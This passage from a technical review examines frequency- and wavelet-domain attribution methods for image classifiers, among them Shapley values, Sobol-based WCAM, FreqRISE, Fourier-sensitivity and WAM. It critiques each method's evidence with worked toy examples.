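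Wang and colleagues' claim that shortcuts transfer between architectures is less secure. They base it on a vision transformer that recognised 82% of Siamese cats and 92% of container ships from the frequencies chosen for the stylised ResNet-18. The cat result is good evidence for the claim. But the ResNet-18 itself recognised only 6% of the ships from those frequencies, so the transformer can't have been using the ResNet's shortcut for ships.

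They also argue that shortcuts harm generalisation, because a network that had learned to recognise zebras by their stripes labelled under 3% of the horses in a new test set as "zebra". But the test counts "zebra" as the correct answer for a horse, so a network that recognised zebras perfectly would also fail it.

Another possible explanation for the false positives is that the network has a default label for strange images, such as those stripped of 95% of their frequencies. Keeping an equal number of randomly chosen frequencies would test this. If the network also labeled those images as container ships, the label would depend little on which frequencies were kept.

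Ranking every frequency in a full-size 224-pixel image takes 25,090 queries per photograph, one for each distinct frequency when mirror pairs are counted as one. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier algorithm for finding shortcuts, which deleted frequencies one after another, because its result depended heavily on the order of deletion. Their own method avoids this by restoring each frequency before removing the next. But order mattered because the effect of removing one frequency depends on which others have already been removed, and restoring them hides that dependence.

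### Redundant and interdependent bands

Suppose an image has just two frequency bands, low and high. Three networks each give it a score of 10 and give 0 to an image with neither band, but they give different scores to an image with only one band.

| | Either band is enough | Both bands are needed | The bands add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the low band only | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Score with the high band only | 10 | 0 | 4 |
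| Drop when the low band goes | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Drop when the high band goes | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Removing one band at a time causes no drop in the first network's score, as if the network used neither band. For the second network, the two drops total 20, although the score is only 10. The drops add up to the score only for the third network.

Redundancy of the first kind is easy to produce. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues built artificial datasets in which one class contained frequencies from all four quarters of the spectrum. On two of these datasets, they deleted two of the four bands from the test images, and the share of that class's images that the classifier recognised changed by about one percentage point. Removing only one of those two bands would probably have had little effect too. Photographs are likely to behave similarly, because a sharp edge spreads its energy over many frequencies,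 and losing any one of them barely changes the edge.

Testing every combination of bands would show which ones the classifier relies on, but $n$ bands have $2^n$ combinations. Twelve bands require 4,096 queries per image, which is feasible. A hundred bands would require far too many, so the methods below sample the combinations.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Start with no bands and add them one at a time in some order, noting how much the score rises with each. A band's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

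$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} \big[V(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - V(P_i^\pi)\big]$$

where $P_i^\pi$ is the set of bands that come before i in the order π and V is the score relative to an image with no bands. In the network where either band is enough, the low band adds 10 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 5. So is the high band's.

Chen, Ren and Yan (2022) apply this to Fourier coefficients in *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They set missing coefficients to zero but never remove the zero frequency, which keeps the image's mean brightness fixed. Their formula treats a frequency and its mirror as separate players, but removing only one of them leaves complex-valued pixels, so an implementation has to pair them. They estimate the values from randomly drawn orders. Each order of n bands takes n − 1 queries, and all orders share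 two more for the full and the empty image, so 100 orders of 12 bands take 1,102 queries.

On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-18 had clearly positive values at low frequencies and values averaging close to zero at high frequencies. The high-frequency values turned negative on adversarially altered images. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18, they stayed near zero on both unaltered and altered images, consistent with the occlusion results.

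A standard network can respond to high frequencies even when their average contribution is near zero, because positive and negative contributions cancel. In ImageNet examples from Chen and colleagues, the helpful components were mostly low-frequency for a goldfish and mostly the high-frequency outline for a shark. When they averaged absolute values instead, they found that adversarial training gave less robustness in classes where a standard network responded more to high frequencies. The correlation was −0.88, over only ten classes.

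*Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024) uses Shapley values to explain a model over a dataset rather than one image at a time. It divides the expected log-likelihood of the predictions, the negative of the usual training loss, among the frequency bands. It covers many ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to EfficientNet. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) presents the same method and supports it with a theorem that the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Bands that contribute equally to every combination must get equal shares, and a band that never changes the score must get zero. Finally, if the score is the sum of two scores, each band's share must be the sum of its shares of those two scores.

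These conditions are reasonable, but meeting them loses information. Each band gets a value of 5 whether the network needs both bands or only one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the function $x_1x_2x_3$, where each variable gets a third of the result regardless of that variable's size. They reply that a convolutional network is approximately linear in the frequency components because convolution is linear, and they consider zero the natural baseline for the same reason. But if networks were linear enough to avoid this problem, removing one frequency at a time would give the right answer and Shapley values would be unnecessary.

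### Sobol indices and the wavelet method

The other remedy is to dim every part of the image by a random amount, many times over, and measure how much the score varies. A part's total Sobol index is the share of that variance that involves the part, alone or in combination with others. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) introduced a practical way to compute this index for regions of an image. The method was meant to address the redundancy problem, in which covering one eye or the mouth may hardly affect the recognition of a face, while covering both may ruin it.

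In *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution to the Wavelet Domain*, Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023) applied this procedure to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. They called the result the Wavelet sCale Attribution Method (WCAM).

The experimenter first computes the wavelet transform of the image. For a 224 × 224-pixel image, this gives a 224 × 224 square of coefficients, with the coarsest in one corner. Explaining every coefficient separately would take far too much computation, so the experimenter divides the square into a 28 × 28 grid. Each of the K = 784 cells covers 64 coefficients of similar scale and position.

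The experimenter then draws two tables of numbers between 0 and 1, A and B, from a quasi-random sequence, which spreads its points more evenly than ordinary random draws do. Each table has N rows and K columns. Each row is one mask, with one number per cell, and 0.3 keeps 30% of the strength of that cell's coefficients. For each cell k, the experimenter also makes a table $C^{(k)}$ by copying A and replacing its column k with column k of B. The experimenter applies each mask to the coefficients, identically in all colour channels, inverts the transform to get an ordinary image, and records the model's score for the class.

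The scores go into a formula known as Jansen's estimator:

$$\hat{S}_{T_k} = \frac{1}{\hat V}\cdot\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[f(A_j) - f(C^{(k)}_j)\big]^2$$

where $\hat V$ is the variance of the N scores from table A. The masks $A_j$ and $C^{(k)}_j$ differ only in cell k, so the difference between their scores comes from that cell. The squared difference between two independent draws is on average twice the variance, hence the 2.

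The additive network from the table has a score of 6 times the strength of the low band plus 4 times that of the high band. Suppose A contains the masks (0.2, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.4), and B contains (0.5, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.9). The A masks score 4.0 and 6.4, with a variance of 2.88. Replacing A's low-band column with B's gives (0.5, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.4), which score 5.8 and 3.4. The squared differences from the original scores are 3.24 and 9, for a total of 12.24. Dividing by 2N = 4 and then by 2.88 gives an index of 1.06 for the low band. The same steps give 0.85 for the high band. The exact values are 0.69 and 0.31, so two masks each in A and B are clearly too few.

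Scoring A, B and all K versions of C takes N(K + 2) queries. Kasmi and colleagues use N = 8, which they call eight designs, so one explanation takes 8 × 786 = 6,288 queries, or about ten and a half minutes per image at ten queries a second. Eight of these queries are optional, because the scores from B are needed only to compute each cell's effect on its own, not the total index. Kasmi and colleagues name the amount of computation as the method's main limitation.

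Eight designs is also a small sample. Each cell's index is an average of eight squared differences, and if the differences roughly follow a bell curve, the standard error of that average is √(2/8), or half, of its value. Kasmi and colleagues chose eight after comparing maps made with 2 to 32 designs, partly by eye. Fel and colleagues used 32 designs for a grid of only 121 cells, which took 3,936 queries. On a grid of 49 cells, they compared the ranking of regions after 1,000 queries, about 20 designs, with the ranking after 10,000 and found a correlation of 0.8. So the order of individual cells in a WCAM map is not very reliable. Sums over all the cells of one scale should be steadier, and a frequency explanation mostly needs those sums. To estimate only the sums, one could use 12 bands instead of 784 cells, and 32 designs would then take 448 queries.

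The coarsest block is exactly 7 grid cells wide with two levels of the transform. A third level halves that to 3.5 cells, at least for wavelets that halve the image exactly, so some cells then mix the coarsest coefficients with finer ones.

Like Shapley values, total Sobol indices can be the same whether either of two bands is enough or both are needed. In the earlier example, if masks switch each band fully on or off at random, each band's index is 0.67 in both networks. The indices also have no sign, so a band that counts against the class looks as important as one that supports it. Fel and colleagues offer a signed variant, which multiplies each index by the sign of the drop after removing that part alone. But for redundant parts, the drop is near zero and its sign is mostly noise. Reporting the single-removal drops next to the indices seems more useful and takes only K + 1 more queries.

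### Results with WCAM

In one of Kasmi and colleagues' examples, a network recognised a fox by its ear and hind leg. A pixel explanation would show both as bright spots. WCAM separates the ear into fur one or two pixels wide and an outline two to four pixels wide, and shows that the leg mattered only as a larger shape. They report that WCAM has better fidelity scores than earlier query-only methods. They also found that adversarially trained models depend more on coarse scales, which is consistent with the earlier Fourier results.

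They also summed the indices within each scale and compared these profiles across 50 images in each of 20 ImageNet classes. More surprisingly, the profiles of two images from the same class differed about as much as those of two images picked at random, and by more than sampling noise would explain. If that is right, a class-wide list of important frequencies, like those in the shortcut study, may describe few of the class's images well.

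How much such maps help users is still an open question. Fel (2024) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, that attribution maps helped real users find biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones. One of his two proposed explanations is that the maps show which parts of an image a model relies on, but not what it detects there. Wavelet maps address part of this problem by adding scale, but his tests didn't include them.

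The most practical use of WCAM so far is a study of solar panels on roofs. Grid operators want to count the panels from aerial photographs, but classifiers often fail when the photographs come from a new source. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2024), in *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models*, trained a ResNet-50 on Google images and tested it on pictures of the same installations from IGN, the French mapping agency. The share of panels it found fell from 99% to 32%. The F1 score, which combines missed panels with false alarms, fell from 0.98 to 0.46. Changing the resolution lowered the F1 score only to 0.89, and moving to images from outside France didn't lower it.

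Aerial images suit wavelets because each scale corresponds to a size on the ground. At Google's native resolution, details one to two pixels wide are 10 to 20 centimetres across. In one image, WCAM showed that the network used the panel at three scales and a nearby swimming pool at only one. In another, the network stopped detecting a panel when the image provider changed, and its attention to details two to eight pixels wide became scattered over the area around the panel.

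These are single examples, and the overall evidence is weak. Kasmi and colleagues tested whether larger changes in the WCAM scale profile went with larger changes in the predicted probability. The correlation was 0.18 with p = 0.19, so chance alone would produce one at least that strong about one time in five. They nevertheless conclude that WCAM "consistently captures the change in behavior". The similarity between the two photographs' coarse content, measured without any explanation method, had a correlation of −0.41 with the change in probability across 4,321 scenes. The p-value for WCAM implies a sample of only around 55, perhaps because explaining both versions of every scene would take 54 million queries.

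Retraining gave better evidence about the role of fine detail. Blurring the training images raised the share of IGN panels found from 30% to 98%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 4% to 51%. A model trained with both the blur and random deletion of 20% of the wavelet coefficients at chosen scales found 47% of panels with 13% false alarms. Fine detail in the Google images was evidently part of the problem, but removing it wasn't enough. This test requires training the model, which someone who can only query it can't do.

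### Random masks for time series

Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FreqRISE*, use the same approach for sound and other time series. They switch random frequencies on or off, query the model, and average the masks, weighting each by the score it produced:

$$\hat{R}_c = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat{y}_c(M_n)\, M_n$$

A frequency gets a high value if the score tends to be high when that frequency is present. The method needs one query per mask, 3,000 for artificial signals and 10,000 for recordings of spoken digits.

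On the artificial signals, Brüsch and colleagues knew which frequencies determined the class. FreqRISE ranked exactly those frequencies highest, both for a model trained on clean signals and for one trained on noisy signals. Two methods that need the network's internals did almost as well on the first model, but found only 52% and 64% of the right frequencies on the second. On the recordings, FreqRISE was ahead for identifying digits, but behind for identifying the speaker's gender when the masks covered both time and frequency.

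The formula gives an irrelevant frequency the average score over all masks, plus sampling noise, instead of zero, so the raw map is almost flat. To clean it up, Brüsch and colleagues keep only the top 0.3% of values. With 2,560 samples per signal, that leaves about four frequencies, which is also the most that could matter in their artificial data. Someone explaining an image classifier wouldn't know in advance how many frequencies could matter.

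### Images the network never saw

All these methods depend on the network's scores for images unlike ordinary photographs. A photograph without its low frequencies looks like grey embossing, and a WCAM mask reduces each cell to a different strength, half on average. The network was not trained on such images, so a low score may be due to their unfamiliarity rather than the missing band.

Retraining on filtered images, as Yin and colleagues did, would avoid testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on. But retraining produces a different network, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the original relied on the frequencies that were kept.

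Fel and colleagues met a related problem when they tried their method on film reviews. By default, their masks deleted about half of the words at a time. The resulting explanations predicted the behaviour of BERT, a language model, less well than deleting single words did (0.662 against 0.531, where lower is better). With masks that deleted far fewer words, their method reached 0.527. They attribute the difference to the default masks often deleting words that were critical to the decision. The scores suggest that masks for images would work better if they kept most coefficients near full strength, although the indices would then describe a smaller range of behaviour and redundancy would be harder to see.

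Changing the baseline from zero to the same band from another photograph can fix part of the problem. The altered image then has a normal amount of energy at every frequency and no longer looks blurred or embossed. For a linear score, this doesn't change the average drop. If the toy row's fast wave adds 3 points, a donor with the opposite wave causes a drop of 6 and a donor with the same wave causes none. When the donors' waves average zero, so does their contribution, and the mean drop is 3, the same as with a zero baseline. A difference between the mean drops for the two baselines therefore shows that the network isn't behaving linearly.

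In a real photograph the frequencies line up at edges, so a band borrowed from another image puts fine edges where the coarse picture has none. The result is an unnatural image, even though its spectrum is natural. The donor band can also contain evidence for another class, in which case the score falls because of what was added rather than what was removed. Averaging over many donors reduces this effect but takes more queries. With ten donors per mask, WCAM would need 62,880 queries instead of 6,288. No baseline is neutral, because setting the band to zero compares the image with one that lacks the band, while using a donor compares it with one that has an ordinary band of the same kind. A frequency can matter a great deal in one comparison and little in the other.

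It is also possible to remove less. Reducing a band by 5% leaves a photograph that looks normal and that the network probably handles normally. If $x_k$ is the band's content and ε the fraction removed, then for small ε

$$f(x) - f(x - \varepsilon x_k) \approx \varepsilon\,\langle \nabla f(x),\, x_k\rangle$$

The drop is then the input gradient multiplied by the band's content. This avoids most of the strangeness, but it no longer tests what happens when the band is absent. In the network where either band is enough, slightly weakening one band changes nothing, so both bands score zero again.

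## Gradients taken with respect to frequency

Every method described so far needs at least one query for each frequency, band or mask it tests. Someone with gradient access can examine all the frequencies of an image at once. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, computes the whole gradient of the score with respect to the input in one forward and one backward pass. Ordinary arithmetic then converts the gradient's per-pixel rates into per-frequency rates without using the network again.

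### The basis trick

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, call this conversion the "basis trick". Write the image as x = Az, where z is the list of coefficients and A is the inverse transform, which adds up the waves. Because A is linear, a small change dz in the coefficients changes the image by A dz. If g is the input gradient, the score f changes by

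$$df = \langle g,\, A\,dz\rangle = \langle A^{*}g,\, dz\rangle$$

The second step moves A to the other side of the product, where it becomes its adjoint A*, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped and complex entries conjugated. The gradient with respect to the coefficients is whatever multiplies dz, so it is A*g. This much is true of any linear transform. The Fourier transform, when normalised to preserve length, is also unitary, which means that its adjoint is its inverse. Since A is the inverse transform, A* is the forward transform $\mathcal{F}$, and

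$$\nabla_z f = \mathcal{F}(g)$$

Take the linear score from the first section, which rises by 1 for each unit of the toy row's slow wave and by 3 for each unit of the fast wave. Its input gradient is (2.07, −1.08, 0.93, −1.92), which doesn't look like anything in particular. Multiplying it by the fast wave at unit length, (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), and adding up gives 3. The same operation with the slow wave gives 1. (With complex coefficients, a frequency and its mirror have to move together, so the effect of changing the pair is the sum of two equal terms.)

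Transforming the gradient in the same way as the row works only if the patterns have length one. The first decomposition of the toy row writes the fast pattern as (1, −1, 1, −1). Raising that pattern's multiplier by 1 raises the score by 6, but transforming the gradient in the same way as the row gives only 1.5. Krishnamachari and colleagues note that the trick also works for cosine and wavelet transforms, but among wavelets it works only for orthogonal ones. Biorthogonal wavelets, which JPEG 2000 uses, aren't unitary and need the adjoint.

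### Fourier-sensitivity

To describe a whole model, Krishnamachari and colleagues take the gradient of the loss for the correct label, average it over the three colour channels, and transform it. They then add up the squared amplitudes in each ring of frequencies around zero and divide by the total, leaving out the mean:

$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k} |\mathcal{F}(g)[u,v]|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\geq 1} |\mathcal{F}(g)[u,v]|^2}$$

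where r(u,v) is the distance from the zero frequency, rounded to a whole number. The model's Fourier-sensitivity is the average of these shares over 1,000 random validation images. It takes 1,000 backward passes, whereas the heat map of 1,985 frequencies on the same number of images takes nearly two million queries.

The profiles varied with the training data. Standard networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were most sensitive to high frequencies, while those trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, were most sensitive to low frequencies. ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle.

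Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on every dataset and architecture tested. Training with Gaussian noise also shifted sensitivity slightly towards low frequencies, as did replacing the textures of the training images with those of paintings and training on CIFAR-10 images with severe noise, blur or JPEG compression. Among architectures trained on ImageNet, Inception-v3 was more sensitive to low frequencies and a vision transformer to middle and high ones, while ResNet-18 responded across the spectrum, but less to the highest frequencies.

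Outer rings contain more frequencies than inner ones, so a gradient with equal power at every frequency would still appear to peak at high frequencies in these profiles. On a 224-pixel image, the peak would be near ring 112, with half of the power beyond ring 89. The reported peak for ImageNet networks is therefore higher than the individual frequencies they are most sensitive to, and the CIFAR-10 result may partly reflect the same effect. This makes the result for adversarially trained models more striking, because their sensitivity is concentrated in the rings with the fewest frequencies.

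Averaging the colour channels first is the other problem. If a network responds to red rising while green falls, the two gradients cancel and the response disappears from the profile.

Krishnamachari and colleagues also compared the profiles with the spectra of adversarial attacks and found a close match. For example, attacks on adversarially trained networks were mostly low-frequency. This is good evidence that adversarial attacks are not high-frequency in general, but the match doesn't independently support the profiles, because standard attacks are computed from the same gradient.

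They write that networks "rely on" some frequencies more than others, but the measure is one of sensitivity. The profile also shows only shares. A network whose gradients are a hundred times smaller at all frequencies gets the same one. (Because the measure is itself differentiable, Krishnamachari and colleagues could also train networks to have a chosen profile.)

### Gradients of wavelet coefficients

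A Fourier gradient shows which waves matter but not where in the image they matter. The Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), which Kasmi and colleagues published in 2025, shows both. It is the gradient-based counterpart of WCAM, the earlier method that took 6,288 queries per image.

The experimenter computes the wavelet transform z = W(x), rebuilds the image from z, runs the network on it, and lets backpropagation continue past the pixels to the coefficients:

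$$\gamma(z) = \left|\frac{\partial f_c\big(W^{-1}(z)\big)}{\partial z}\right|$$

Software differentiates through the inverse transform directly, so the result is also correct for biorthogonal wavelets. If the network's owner shares only pixel gradients, an outsider could compute the same map by applying the adjoint of the inverse transform to them.

The raw map is noisy, so WAM has two refined versions. The smoothed version adds Gaussian noise to the image, computes the gradient for each of n noisy copies, and averages. The path-integrated version starts from a baseline $z_0$, normally with all coefficients at zero, and averages the gradient along the straight line to the actual coefficients:

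$$\gamma_{\text{IG}}(z) = (z-z_0)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(W^{-1}(z_0+\alpha(z-z_0))\big)}{\partial z}\,d\alpha$$

The raw version takes one backward pass, and the other two take one for each noisy copy or step along the path. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, 25 copies take about as much as 75 queries, because each copy also needs a forward pass.

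The raw and smoothed versions measure sensitivity. The path-integrated version comes closer to measuring reliance, because it multiplies the average gradient by the image's content, and its values add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. Kasmi and colleagues state that this sum rule requires a smooth wavelet, which excludes the Haar wavelet, a simple kind that takes differences between neighbours. That restriction seems unnecessary, because rebuilding an image from its coefficients is a linear operation, and therefore differentiable, whatever the wavelet's shape.

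Because the path-integrated map multiplies gradients by the image's content, and photographs hold most of their energy at coarse scales, the map gives those scales more weight even if the network doesn't. To test whether the maps depend on what a network has learned, Kasmi and colleagues reset a ResNet-18's layers to their initial values one after another. The path-integrated maps changed less than the smoothed ones. The researchers attribute this to a preference for low frequencies that even untrained networks have, but the image's own coefficients could produce the same result. Comparing models on the same images is safer because the content is the same for each model. Across 1,000 ImageNet explanations, three adversarially trained ResNets gave more weight to coarse scales than a standard one.

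### WAM's scores on ImageNet

Kasmi and colleagues tested WAM with four measures. Insertion starts from a blank image, adds the original image's features from most to least important, and records the area under the curve of the predicted probability. Deletion removes the features in the same order, so a lower score is better. They define faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score. μ-fidelity removes random sets of features and correlates each set's summed importance with the resulting drop in probability.

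These are averages over ResNet, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet and DeiT, with 1,000 validation images for each.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Faithfulness | μ-fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.214 | 0.189 | 0.025 | 0.179 |
| SmoothGrad (pixel gradients, smoothed) | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.009 | 0.222 |
| Integrated Gradients (pixel gradients along a path) | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.228 |
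| GradCAM (gradients at a late layer) | 0.406 | 0.299 | 0.107 | 0.164 |
| WAM, smoothed | 0.539 | 0.153 | 0.386 | 0.213 |
| WAM, path-integrated | 0.473 | 0.099 | 0.373 | 0.171 |

WAM has a very large lead in faithfulness but none on μ-fidelity. The faithfulness lead probably isn't all due to better attribution. The features inserted for WAM are wavelet coefficients, and a small fraction of those can produce a recognisable picture, while the same fraction of pixels produces scattered dots. Ranking the coefficients by size alone, without using the network, would show how much of the lead comes from the wavelets, but the benchmark doesn't include this comparison.

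A test of location provides better evidence. On 1,456 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with boxes drawn around objects, WAM's strongest point fell inside the right object's box for 54% to 63% of images, depending on the network and version, compared with 44% to 53% for GradCAM. However, the test measures agreement with human annotations, and a network may have used something outside the box.

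Kasmi and colleagues' evidence that the explanations don't depend on the wavelet looks suspicious. Switching between three families of wavelets left the image scores identical to eight decimal places, but adding the top coefficients of different wavelets gives different partial images, so the scores should differ at least slightly. Perhaps the scoring step used the same wavelet each time.

### Masks found by gradient descent

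The methods in the previous section used random masks, but an experimenter can also search for the best one, as Fong and Vedaldi did with pixels. In wavelets, their search for the smallest deletion that destroys the network's answer becomes

$$\min_{m}\; f_c\big(W^{-1}(z\odot m)\big) + \alpha\,\|1-m\|_1$$

where m is the mask and the second term penalises deletion. The reverse search looks for the smallest set of coefficients that preserves the answer:

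$$\min_{m}\; -f_c\big(W^{-1}(z\odot m)\big) + \alpha\,\|m\|_1$$

Kasmi and colleagues describe how CartoonX (2022) moved this kind of search to wavelets and ShearletX (2023) moved it to shearlets, which are like wavelets stretched and slanted to fit edges in many directions. Both can pick out edges and textures as well as regions. Changing the transform is enough to make the same search produce a Fourier mask, in which each frequency and its mirror share one strength.

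All these searches are defined using only the network's scores for masked images, so anyone with query access can check a finished mask with one query. "Black box" in Fong and Vedaldi's title refers to this, but their solver uses gradients. It starts with a mask, computes how the score would change with each of the mask's values, takes a small step in the best direction, and repeats. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to one mask value is the corresponding coefficient multiplied by the score's gradient with respect to the masked coefficient, so one backward pass gives the derivatives for all the mask's values.

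Estimating 150,528 derivatives by changing one mask value at a time would take 150,529 queries per step. A mask with 12 bands needs only 13, so 500 steps would take 6,500 queries. Access to gradients is therefore needed mostly for detailed masks, and better ways of estimating gradients from scores reduce that need further.

Kasmi and colleagues ran their own version for 500 steps on each of 1,000 images. They could set up to 90% of the wavelet coefficients to zero while keeping the class score as high as the original or higher. As they increased α, the background disappeared first, then colour, and eventually the object's shape. They conclude that the ResNet depends heavily on texture. (Their printed formula minimises both the score and the mask's size, which would favour an empty image. The results match the preserving search above, so the sign of the score is presumably a misprint.)

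Image compression routinely discards most wavelet coefficients without visible damage, so the 90% figure is less remarkable than it sounds. The more informative finding is that the network could do without colour and background, whose removal a viewer would notice. A score above the original's is also somewhat suspect. The solver can set each coefficient separately, so it may have found a combination that raises the network's score rather than the part of the photograph that originally produced the answer.

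### Fourier Feature Attribution

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Feature Attribution*, give each frequency of a single image a score. Their method needs the input gradient of the loss, and therefore white-box access, but only one backward pass. It multiplies the image by the gradient pixel by pixel, transforms the product, and subtracts the amplitude of the original image:

$$\text{Score} = |\mathcal{F}(x\odot g)| - |\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

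They tested it on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Keeping 8% of the frequencies preserved the transformer's original answer on 80% of images, and keeping 10% preserved ResNet-50's on 70%. Four of their example pictures keep only 150 frequencies, about 0.3% of the total, and the transformer still classifies them correctly.

However, the formula is hard to justify. Slightly reducing one frequency changes the score by an amount that depends on the product of the image's and the gradient's coefficients at that frequency. Liu and colleagues instead multiply the image by the gradient and then transform the result, which mixes many pairs of frequencies. With the toy row and the linear score above, their formula gives 13.5 to the fast wave and 4.3 to the slow one, although removing the fast wave lowers the score by 3 and removing the slow one lowers it by 7.1.

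The subtraction also compares quantities in different units, so multiplying the loss by ten can change the ranking. When the network is confident, the gradient is close to zero and the result is close to $-|\mathcal{F}(x)|$. The frequencies are then ranked by their strength in the image alone, weakest first. This ranking would be hard to reconcile with the good results unless the implementation rescales the gradient or reverses the order.

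One published result also supports this. Liu and colleagues measured how class-specific the important frequencies are by counting those that scored highly in only a few classes. They found exactly 4,214 for both ResNet-50 and the transformer. A second measure, of how concentrated the scores are within a class, was 2.935 and 2.934 respectively. Two such different networks should agree this closely only if the scores mostly describe the images rather than the networks.

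They also argue that deletion tests suit frequencies better than pixels, because blackening a pixel adds a new signal, whereas zeroing a frequency removes one. But both operations subtract one component from a sum, and zeroing a frequency can also add a new signal. Removing the fast wave from the pixels (9, 7, 1, 1) gives (8.5, 7.5, 0.5, 1.5), which adds a contrast between the last two pixels. The argument therefore doesn't show that frequencies are the better choice, though they may be for a particular network.

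### Frequency bands in the service of pixel maps

*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of the same name, FAMPE, which produces an ordinary map of important pixels. FAMPE needs 200 input gradients per map but, despite its name, doesn't read the model's parameters. It uses frequencies to choose the images at which to compute the gradients.

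For each image, FAMPE finds the radius in the spectrum that encloses 90% of the energy, excluding the mean, and treats frequencies inside it as low and those outside as high. It multiplies each band by its own random noise, then weights the low band by α and the high band by 1 − α. It makes 20 such variants, averages their loss gradients, and moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss. After ten steps, it calculates each pixel's importance by multiplying the pixel's change at each step by its gradient and summing the products.

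Yavari and colleagues compared FAMPE with AttEXplore, an earlier method that perturbs all frequencies alike, on 1,000 ImageNet images for each of five networks. With the best fixed α for each network, FAMPE's insertion score was 15.4% higher than AttEXplore's on MaxViT-T, 3.7% to 5.5% higher on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, and the same on Inception-v3. Choosing α separately for each image raised FAMPE's average over the five networks from 0.425 to 0.460, compared with 0.403 for AttEXplore. They made that choice using a shortened insertion test, so some of the improvement in insertion score follows from the selection method, as they point out. Their independent check against object boxes showed a clear gain on MaxViT-T and mixed results on the other networks, including a loss on Inception-v3.

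They suggest that the best α may indicate which band matters to a network. The best values of 0.1 for MaxViT-T and 0.4 for Inception-v3 favour the high band, while those of 0.7 or 0.8 for the other three networks favour the low band. This is almost the reverse of the Fourier-sensitivity profiles, in which Inception-v3 was more sensitive to low frequencies and a vision transformer to middle and high frequencies. The two results needn't conflict, because α also changes the image. At 0.1, the low frequencies shrink to a tenth of their strength, so the gradients come from images that are close to high-pass filtered. The α that gives the best pixel map could therefore favour a different band from the one the network uses on the original photograph.

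The image classifiers in all these studies date from 2022 or earlier. Applying the methods to the image encoder of a newer open-weight model would be straightforward, but the profiles found so far may not carry over.

### Saturation

A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, so, like removing one band at a time, it can miss the importance of redundant bands. If l and h are the strengths of the low and high bands, from 0 to 1, the score is 10(l + h − lh) for the earlier network that needs only one of the bands and 10lh for the one that needs both. With both bands at full strength, the gradient for each band is 0 in the first network and 10 in the second.

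Integrating the gradients along the path from 0 to 1 gives 5 to each band in both networks. This corrects the misleading zeros but, like Shapley values, does not distinguish redundancy from interdependence. It also requires choosing a baseline again, and Yavari and colleagues cite earlier work in which equally reasonable baselines highlighted different regions of the same image.

Probabilities also saturate. With two classes, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. At p = 0.999, that factor is about 0.001. It cancels out in a profile of shares such as Fourier-sensitivity, but it affects maps that compare sizes between images. Using logits instead of probabilities avoids this problem.

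### Kinks and smoothing noise

Many networks are built from units that output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it. The score therefore has kinks, where its slope changes abruptly. Suppose the score includes the term 3 × max(0, h − 0.9), where h is the strength of the toy row's fast wave. This term's gradient with respect to h is 3 at h = 1 but zero at h = 0.85. With millions of kinks, two images that look the same can have quite different gradients. Pooling and striding, which reduce the resolution inside a network, also add high-frequency noise to gradients. A method called FORGrad filters out this noise.

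Averaging over noisy copies smooths out the kinks, but the result depends on how much noise the experimenter adds. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) explain why in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. They use "frequency" to mean how fast the score goes up and down as a pixel's value changes, rather than how fast brightness varies across the image.

Suppose one component of the score is sin(2πωt), where t is the pixel's value. Its derivative is 2πω cos(2πωt), so taking the gradient amplifies fast components in proportion to ω. Averaging over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ shrinks them. Together, the two steps multiply the component's strength by

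$$2\pi\omega\, e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$$

which is largest at ω = 1/(2πσ). Smoothed gradients therefore emphasise one range of components and suppress those on either side, and doubling the noise halves the frequency they emphasise most. With noise of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the peak is at about 1.6 cycles, and with 0.2 it is at about 0.8. Two smoothed maps of the same decision can disagree without either containing a mistake.

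Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend squaring the gradients before averaging, partly so that positive and negative values don't cancel. They derive a similar filter for this version, but their formula can't be exact as printed, because its value is the same for every image. For the single sine component, the average of the squared gradient is

$$2\pi^2\omega^2\big[1 + e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}\cos(4\pi\omega t)\big]$$

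As the noise increases, this approaches 2π²ω², which still favours high-frequency components. But the ResNet-50 maps get smoother with more noise, so the smoothing must have another cause, perhaps that the network's score varies less among very noisy images.

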